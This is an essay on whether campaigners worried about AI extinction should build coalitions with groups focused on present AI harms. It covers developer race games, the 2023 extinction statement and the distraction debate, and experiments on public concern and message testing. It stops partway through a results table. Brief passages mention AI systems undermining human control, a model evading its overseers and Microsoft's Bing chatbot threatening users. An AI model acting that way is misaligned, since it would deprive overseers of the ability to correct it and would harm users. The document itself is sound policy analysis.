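# Broad public coalitions on AI harms as a route to reducing existential risk, and the objection that they dilute the focus

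## The proposal and the objections to it

People oppose artificial intelligence (AI) for very different reasons. Some researchers and campaigners fear that it could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Unions object to employers using it to replace their members, parents to chatbots that have encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and residents of small towns to the data centres that run it. People who fear extinction disagree about whether to campaign alongside these other groups. Some argue that the best way to address the gravest risks is to treat AI as a problem society already has, which regulators, affected communities and the public can act on together now. Others raise the dilution objection, fearing that such a broad agenda would weaken work on the most severe dangers.

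In March 2026 about 200 people joined a protest in San Francisco called "Stop the AI Race", most of them worried that AI could take over the world and kill people. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes it as the largest AI safety protest in American history; earlier ones had drawn about 25. Six months before, hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population around 8,000), to oppose a single data centre. More than a hundred of them spoke, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. A campaigner from the San Francisco protest could see them as potential allies, or as people who would stop campaigning once the developer withdrew, as it later did.

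For years, the question of broad public coalitions hardly came up. A campaign aimed at officials and laboratory staff can do without broad public support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, and that advocates have only recently begun paying for popular online videos.

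### The terms of the dispute

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as biased decisions, lost jobs, deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), and harm to children and to people living near data centres. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, object to calling existential risks "long term" and present harms "near term", since bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and an uncontrollable system might do serious harm within a decade.

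Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for it because the boundary changes as the technology advances, so a law with a fixed threshold will become outdated. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. This definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025).

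Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, name three conditions for it. The systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must tend to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is; some think extinction is plausible, and others think the whole scenario is implausible. The third condition matters most for a public campaign, because companies and governments decide where to deploy a system, and do so under economic pressure.

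Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as unions, charities, faith groups and campaigns. Salience is how highly the public ranks an issue against others, which is separate from its opinion on the issue. For example, a voter may tell a pollster that AI is frightening but choose a candidate based on housing prices.

### A race between two developers

Supporters of public pressure often start from the claim that each AI developer, acting sensibly by its own lights, helps to produce a danger that none of them wants. Writers on AI policy loosely call any situation like this a coordination problem. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, while working at OpenAI, gave an early statement of the problem among AI developers in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Careful testing takes time and money, and the first company to market may keep its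 lead, so competition can push every company to spend less on safety than it would if it could count on the others to be careful too. Askell and her colleagues conceded that the lead might be worth little, which would weaken the pressure.

OpenAI's charter states the same worry about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon voiced support. Such statements are easy to make, and critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead.

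In this invented example, two developers, A and B, each choose between caution and racing. The first number in each cell is what A gets, in whatever units it cares about, and the second is what B gets.

| | B is cautious | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being cautious. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being cautious. Racing is better by 1 either way, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by being cautious. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes real AI development the same way, with each developer better off accelerating whether or not its competitors hold back.

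If a court, a regulator or angry customers impose a penalty of 1.5 on racing, a developer facing a cautious rival gets 2.5 from racing and 3 from caution. Against a racing rival, it gets 0.5 from racing and 1 from caution. Any penalty above 1 makes caution the best choice whatever the other developer does. The hope behind public pressure is that a large enough penalty will deter developers from racing without anyone having to change their minds about AI.

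Suppose instead that the penalty of 1.5 applies to publishing deepfakes without a label. A developer that labels them avoids the penalty whether it races or not. A developer that ignores the rule incurs it either way, so racing now yields 2.5 or 0.5, depending on the rival, and caution yields 1.5 or −0.5. Racing still yields 1 more than caution. The worry about dilution is that such a law may do a great deal for the people in the pictures but leave the race unchanged.

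The size and reach of a penalty matter as well as its target. A penalty below 1 changes nobody's choice. A penalty that binds only A makes A cautious while B keeps racing, leaving A with 1 and B with 4, which is one reason supporters of the proposal want it to be global. Actual laws are harder to sort than the example suggests, because a penalty that appears to target other conduct can also discourage racing. If more testing would have prevented a chatbot from harming a child, a rule that makes companies pay for that harm makes skipping tests more expensive, and to that extent it penalizes racing.

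Game theorists call the structure in the table a prisoner's dilemma. As *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) explains, the order of the payoffs defines it: racing alone (4) beats mutual caution (3), which beats mutual racing (2), which beats being cautious while the other races (1). A coordination game, by contrast, has more than one stable outcome. The table would become one if the lone racer's payoff fell from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because racing even alone brings a serious chance of disaster. Caution would then be the better reply to caution (3 against 2.5) and racing the better reply to racing (2 against 1), so two cautious developers would stay cautious and two racing ones would keep racing. Askell and colleagues list trust among the things that help companies cooperate. Trust can settle the outcome of the coordination game, but it is useless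 in a prisoner's dilemma played once, because racing is the better choice even against a rival certain to be cautious.

The developers' incentives to race depend on how dangerous the technology is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria, and at high risk, restraint is the only one. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until release, which is an argument for disclosure rules.

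Developers who think the danger is small may see no dilemma. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a player in a pair that always plays safe expects 59 points, while a player in a pair that never does expects 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Playing safe therefore leaves both players better off only if the risk of disaster is above about 13 per cent. If real companies and governments act on their own estimates of the risk, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to keep warning about it, whatever else they campaign on.

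### What breadth might add

One argument for a broad coalition is that different AI harms share causes. Bristow and colleagues observe that people worried about bias and people worried about uncontrollable AI both want to address competitive pressure and weak accountability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a race in which every company invests less in safety than it would prefer. If haste leads companies to release both harmful chatbots and uncontrollable models, reducing it would help with both problems.

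Because current harms and existential risks share causes, the same legal tools may help with both, such as outside audits, mandatory incident reports, and liability for harm. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found work on auditing and on gaps in governance in both research communities. If legislators required incident reports to help today's victims, those reports could later reveal that a model had evaded its overseers. Supporters of the requirement need not back it for the same reasons, an arrangement known as an incompletely theorized agreement.

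Another argument for broad coalitions is that they can bring more political force. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, drew around 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in support. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly argues that the extinction-focused community raised public alarm before it had built a coalition able to turn anxiety into political action.

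A broad coalition might also bring in the knowledge and consent of those affected. Workers, patients and parents see failures that laboratory tests miss, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that work on AI safety includes almost no participatory research, in which such people take part. On consent, Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) defends a halt to data-centre building only as leverage for democratic control over AI.

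### What it might cost

The most obvious danger is that a broad coalition's message becomes unclear. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* contrasts the climate movement, whose factions at least agree on slowing the warming, with striking Hollywood writers, data-centre protesters and researchers writing about superhuman machines, who have little in common. These groups might form a conflationary alliance, in which they all rally to a word such as "safety" but each understands it differently. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the focus of their own report, dropping from the 2026 edition the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions that the 2025 edition covered, partly because other bodies study them.

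Policy substitution occurs when a popular but weakly relevant measure replaces one that would reduce severe risk, as the deepfake penalty might in the two-developer game. People who never mention extinction have a similar fear. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) welcome the local debates but worry that attention to the buildings distracts from the growing power of the companies that own them.

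One objection is the risk of movement capture, in which people whose aims differ from the founders' come to direct a movement. Extinction campaigners want allies because they are few, but this also means they would be a minority in any mass coalition. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects them to lose control of such a coalition.

Finally, a broad coalition could lose credibility or cross-party support. Water use is the most common complaint against data centres, but Understanding AI judges it greatly exaggerated. The blogger Andy Masley argues that safety advocates should not repeat the bad statistics behind the backlash, even if it might slow AI down. A coalition that seems to belong to one party could lose the other's votes, and Bristow and colleagues warn that partisan capture of the debate would lead to regulatory deadlock.

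### Two research communities

Some of the mistrust between these possible allies began in universities and laboratories, before the campaigns. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace both "AI ethics" and "AI safety" in their present form to the mid-2010s. AI ethics came out of work on biased algorithms, critical theory and the social study of science, and grew faster as systems already in use caused documented harm. Its two main conferences began in 2018. AI safety started from Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on existential risk, got a technical programme from the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and drew heavily on effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Many in ethics came to believe that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people already harmed (the distraction objection),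 while some in safety likened focusing only on those harms to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. The two sides mostly ignored each other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, although about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified some 3,500 papers with a language model, checked its work, and put 95.4 per cent in the category of no real engagement with the other field. Many of those papers address narrow technical faults that gave their writers no reason to engage, and only 32 attacked the other side outright.

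## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher at Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reports that a few prominent researchers saw it first, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached the large AI companies, where some employees signed too.

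More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Neither the third, Yann LeCun of Meta, nor any of Meta's leaders had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories listed under the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include people from well outside computing, such as the climate writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe.

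The signatories were a varied group of experts and executives, but their message was narrow. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, deliberately kept it short. He told Roose that he had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported that it drew more than 1,000 signatures, but that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the pause. Senior people at all three companies signed Hendrycks's statement, which proposed no remedy.

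Because of that omission, the statement committed nobody to anything. In terms of the two-developer game, it put no penalty on racing, so a chief executive could sign it and race as before. At most it could persuade developers that the danger was larger than they had thought. Its brevity also let people sign with different things in mind. The security specialist Bruce Schneier later wrote that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than on the word "extinction".

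### The critics

Many researchers who worked on present harms were angry. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of their early reactions. Joanna Bryson, a scholar of AI policy, called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act, which was then close to adoption. The law professor Ryan Calo replied that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, corrupting information and using up natural resources. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, thought dwelling on extinction implied that other harms were not happening or did not matter, when research money and attention were already scarce.

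*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) came out a day after the statement. It accepts that AI may go rogue one day, but treats careless and malicious people as the more urgent problem, since they could use AI to do the same damage much sooner.

Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, made the charge of distraction most directly in *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023). She pointed to systems that wrongly label people as criminal suspects and to self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. She wrote that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She did not oppose work to prevent fatal AI systems, and she wanted governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons. She also suggested that companies claiming to fear extinction could prove it by not releasing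 the tools they say might cause it.

Bryson's accusation is about motive, whereas Riedl and Buolamwini were worried about effects. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a statement that an executive signs insincerely could be harmless, while one that a professor signs sincerely could still deprive research on bias of support.

### How extinction talk could crowd out present harms

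In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for Noema magazine that July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that a focus on extinction would distract from other AI harms. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a frightening idea can come to dominate a debate.

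The distraction objection is that attention and money for AI's problems are limited, and talk of extinction takes some of both that would otherwise have gone to present harms. On this view, people suffer as a result who otherwise would not have.

The objection depends on its third step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If extinction takes three of those days, present harms lose three. But the warnings might also persuade legislators to spend fifteen days on AI, four of them on extinction. Present harms would then get eleven days, one more than before, even though their share of the total had fallen. The distraction objection holds only in the first case, and we can't tell which case we are in just from knowing that attention is limited.

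Richards and colleagues added that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, whereas putting known harms first does not leave humanity more exposed to extinction. They compared the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If an outcome is treated as infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it outweighs any ordinary harm. They also expected any AI capable of killing everyone to need things that do not yet exist, such as a fully automated supply chain, and thought that people could intervene at each step towards them. They warned that rules written with a superintelligence in mind could obstruct other rules. For instance, limits on releasing models openly might make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

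If they were right about the asymmetry, people who fear extinction could campaign on present harms alone and lose nothing. But that depends on the checkpoints being visible and on someone acting when AI reaches one, so it won't reassure anyone who expects companies to race past them.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed another version of the objection, in which extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to future systems. They found no evidence that extinction talk increases hype or investment. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and could also explain the growth in extinction talk.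 On the executives' influence, Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that many academics and others with no stake in the companies had also signed the statement. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so this is not a neutral assessment, though the point about ChatGPT does not depend on who makes it.

### The signatories' reply

Hendrycks immediately answered that societies can manage several risks at once. He wrote on Twitter that it would be reckless to look only at present harms and also reckless to ignore them. Few would disagree, but this didn't address the critics' complaint, which was about what society was actually doing.

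Brauner and Chan (2023) went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article published that August. Both had volunteered to help write the statement and collect signatures. They answered the question of motive by saying that most signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They answered the charge of distraction by arguing that present harms and extinction risk have the same root causes.

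The first cause they named is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. One health system used past spending to judge how much care patients needed, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less had been spent. A far more capable system that pursued the wrong goal could be impossible to correct. The second cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened and insulted users. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty.

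Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies: democratic oversight of computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of funding from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects. If these work as they hoped, the third step of the distraction objection is much weaker, because work on one problem also partly addresses the other.

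But problems with a common cause can still need different solutions. The Dutch families needed an official who would listen to them. Brauner and Chan suggested monitoring very large uses of computing power as a form of oversight, but this would presumably not have helped the families, because scoring tax files takes little computing power. Audits fit Brauner and Chan's argument better, because a single audit can look for both kinds of problem. They conceded that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

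Hendrycks left all four remedies out of the statement, which made it easier for executives to sign but gave the critics no indication that the signatories would support anything useful to them. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic, did not expect such support. She described people who campaign on existential risk as "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, and complained that they overlooked what AI's critics had been doing for years.

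Sætra and Danaher hoped that the two sides could borrow a method from corporate risk managers, who plot each risk by its likelihood and impact and respond in proportion. A chemical company, for example, plans both for a spill next month and for the end of its business model. They admitted that this would not satisfy critics who see ranking risks as itself an exercise of power. They saw a slim chance of an incompletely theorized agreement with those critics, limited to algorithm audits and bans on military AI.

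### What happened to attention and money in 2023

The third step is a factual claim, but in 2023 most people on both sides accepted or rejected it without looking at any evidence. At the end of that year, someone who worked in AI governance, and who admitted to siding more with those worried about extinction, collected five kinds of evidence on it.

The first was policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, the main American measure after the statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, among other things, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference, privacy and workers' rights, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one. The British government's summit at Bletchley that November supports the critics' case, because three of its four roundtables on risk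 covered subjects related to extinction.

Google searches for leading critics and their organisations were mostly as high during and after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it. A statistical model of searches since January 2022 estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for interest in AI as a whole. The effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of them. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of their usual variation), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 and for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

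These estimates are reliable only if no hidden influence moved several of these topics together, as the model assumes. That assumption is doubtful because journalists who covered the statement often wanted a critic to quote, and a reader who then looked up Bender had not necessarily become more interested in bias.

Critics also gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and three, including Bender, saw sudden jumps around the time of the extinction coverage. Their funding did not fall. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three, an increase from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for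 such work, without giving a deadline.

The last of the five pieces of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism, where concern about the distant effects of climate change has coexisted with action on air pollution. It is the weakest, because rich countries had begun to get air pollution under control before they took up climate change, and some people who work on local environmental problems complain that climate absorbs all the attention.

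The evidence makes a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely. A slower loss is harder to rule out. Foundations take months to settle a grant, so some of the 2023 money may reflect decisions made before the statement. ChatGPT had also made every AI topic more prominent, so work on present harms could have gained a good deal of support and still received less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the statement had not been published.

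### Three experiments on public concern

Experiments can provide the missing comparison, at least for individual opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Each sample was balanced for ideology and gender.

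They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years and how large their impact would be.

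In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that present harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction.

The extinction headlines did somewhat raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, some will look significant by chance.

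If the distraction objection is right, the same headlines should lower ratings of present harms. The table shows the effects Hoes and Gilardi reported. The last column gives the corrected p-value, which is conventionally significant below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
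| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are positive, and in the only clearly significant one, extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about present harms. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in perceived impact in the second study, is the largest effect in the table but narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, which had more participants. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction. That is more cautious than their title, and I think rightly so, because the results make a large and reliable effect on concern unlikely but don't prove that there is none.

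The method also limits what any result could show. Participants can rate every danger at nine out of ten because rating scales have no fixed total, but the objection concerns limited resources, such as a legislature's time. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individual minds and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

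The experiments also don't test the dilution objection, which concerns the opposite effect. People who fear extinction worry that talk of bias and lost jobs might make the public less concerned about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about present harms, but they reported only the effects of the extinction headlines. Even if talk of present harms didn't reduce concern about losing control, it would take a different kind of experiment to find out which messages lead people to act.

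### The two camps since

By 2025 some critics had moved from dismissing long-term risk to disputing the priority others give it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and wants governments to regulate highly capable models now. It objects to debates that centre on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, and that treat AGI's arrival as inevitable.

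Loi and colleagues accept that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other. But they think longtermism, the idea that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, prevents this. If extinction would mean the loss of an almost unlimited number of future lives, then even a 1 per cent chance of it outweighs any present injustice, which leaves the two sides with nothing to negotiate.

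Even without counting future generations, a 1 per cent chance of killing the roughly 8 billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and colleagues make a stronger objection when they question the 1 per cent itself. Such figures come from experts' personal judgements about something that has never happened, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. They also hold that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights, and a better probability estimate would not settle that disagreement.

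They offer evidence about institutions, which the experiments could not. Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2022 its fellowship programme placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have had money and access, but not that work on present harms lost either as a result. Donors from effective altruism might otherwise have paid for malaria nets rather than audits of hiring software.

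Loi and colleagues also describe how present harms could lead to existential ones. They argue that violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and governments that cannot cooperate cannot deal with threats to everyone's survival. They admit that the claim about which risks longtermists neglect needs more empirical research. But if their argument about democracy is right, a campaign against abusive uses of AI could reduce existential risk without mentioning it.

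Experts do not divide neatly into two camps. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, participants chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, each risk would have been picked by 12.5 per cent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks were picked most often, by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied at 21.6 per cent.

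Roytburg and Miller found, though, that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with their own side. They used keywords and a language model to pick out papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers they picked, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. They then linked co-authors and found that 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

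They also warned that contact depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure is still 52.9 per cent when the labels are shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the way co-authorship works. Co-authorship is also a narrow measure, because people can read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

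Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the papers' content. Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement, has since tried to find problems the two fields could work on together. The large majority of the papers do not engage with the other field. Of the rest, 72 mention its concerns alongside their own without really connecting them, and 59 try to build common ground. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, but only 26 ethics papers did so. The quarrel that newspapers covered heavily in 2023 rarely appears in the research literature.

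These counts are approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's classifications by hand, and at first their own judgements agreed only moderately with the model's output. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgements, but the explanations may have biased those changes.

Their most useful result for a coalition is that about one in seven of the papers that engage with the other field, whether hostile or friendly, discuss the race between developers and largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions. These papers disagree mainly about whether companies and states can make credible promises to cooperate. Interest in public oversight is much less even. Among the papers that try to build common ground, 13 of the 38 from the safety side discuss the knowledge and powers that public overseers need, but only one of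 the 21 from the ethics side does.

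## Experiments on which AI harms move people to act

Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines about extinction and measured only how much they worried about AI, which people can do without acting. A campaign also needs people who will sign a petition, write to a representative or attend a meeting. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction do not move people to do these things, and that campaigns should lead with harms to jobs and children instead.

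Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and lobbyists largely settle policy on issues the public ranks low, and that voters gain influence as an issue rises in the ranking. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, yet 57 per cent were worried about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people see AI as part of what is making their lives more pressured and less secure, rather than as a problem in its own right, and that a campaign can start from those concerns.

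Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously. They share Leicht's doubts about a popular movement devoted to AI safety alone, but they think a movement about everyday harms could win laws that also make a catastrophe less likely.

### Why warnings of extinction might fail

They give three psychological reasons why such warnings fail, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these reasons applies to AI.

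One explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people cling to their existing beliefs and minimise or reject the message. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" to attract attention and then provoke this reaction. They suggest that people who already work on AI safety, and who were moved by early warnings, are unusual. That may be so, but it makes the theory hard to test, because anyone who responds to a warning can be counted as an exception.

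Nuclear weapons fit the theory poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves list *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, among the films that changed public opinion. They attribute its success to experience, since audiences knew the pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered the bombing of the Second World War. If they are right, a message about mass death can work when people have something to picture, and the tendency to avoid thinking about death is a weaker obstacle than the theory implies.

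People also underestimate exponential growth, but this should weaken warnings about both self-improving AI and job losses, so it can't explain why warnings about jobs would do better. Suppose some measure of AI's ability doubles every six months. After five years it will have doubled ten times and be 1,024 times as large, but someone who imagines ten equal steps will expect it to be 11 times as large. That person will see little urgency in a story about AI that rapidly improves itself, and will also underestimate how soon AI could do most office work.

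Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the self-reference effect, which is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. A parent can imagine losing a child more easily than an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through. Google search data provide some evidence that the effect applies to AI. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and may not predict lasting action.

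An experiment described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the same explanation but suggests a different remedy. It compared several stories about harm from AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only story set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. Campaigners could therefore keep talking about severe risks but tell the story of a particular victim. However, a nerve agent attack is much less severe than extinction and easier to picture.

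### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Fifteen questions with four messages each make 60 showings per person. With 18 messages, each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average, and each message was shown about 3,540 times across the whole survey. A simple way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divide by the number of times it was shown. For example, using invented counts, a message with 1,300 best choices and 500 worst choices scores (1,300 − 500) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.23, and one with 600 best and 1,100 worst scores about −0.14. If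 people chose at random, a message would be chosen as best in a quarter of its showings and as worst in another quarter, so it would score zero.

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's rating scales, this method forces people to choose, which better matches the situation of a campaign that can fit only one message on its leaflet. The results by theme were as follows.

| Theme | Overall result | Where it did best or worst |
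|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average | Strong among people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages | Strong among people aged 65 and over and among women; second choice of non-parents |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest |
| Inequality | More often chosen as least compelling | Strongest at ages 25 to 34 |
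| Mental health | More often chosen as least compelling | Strongest at ages 35 to 44 |
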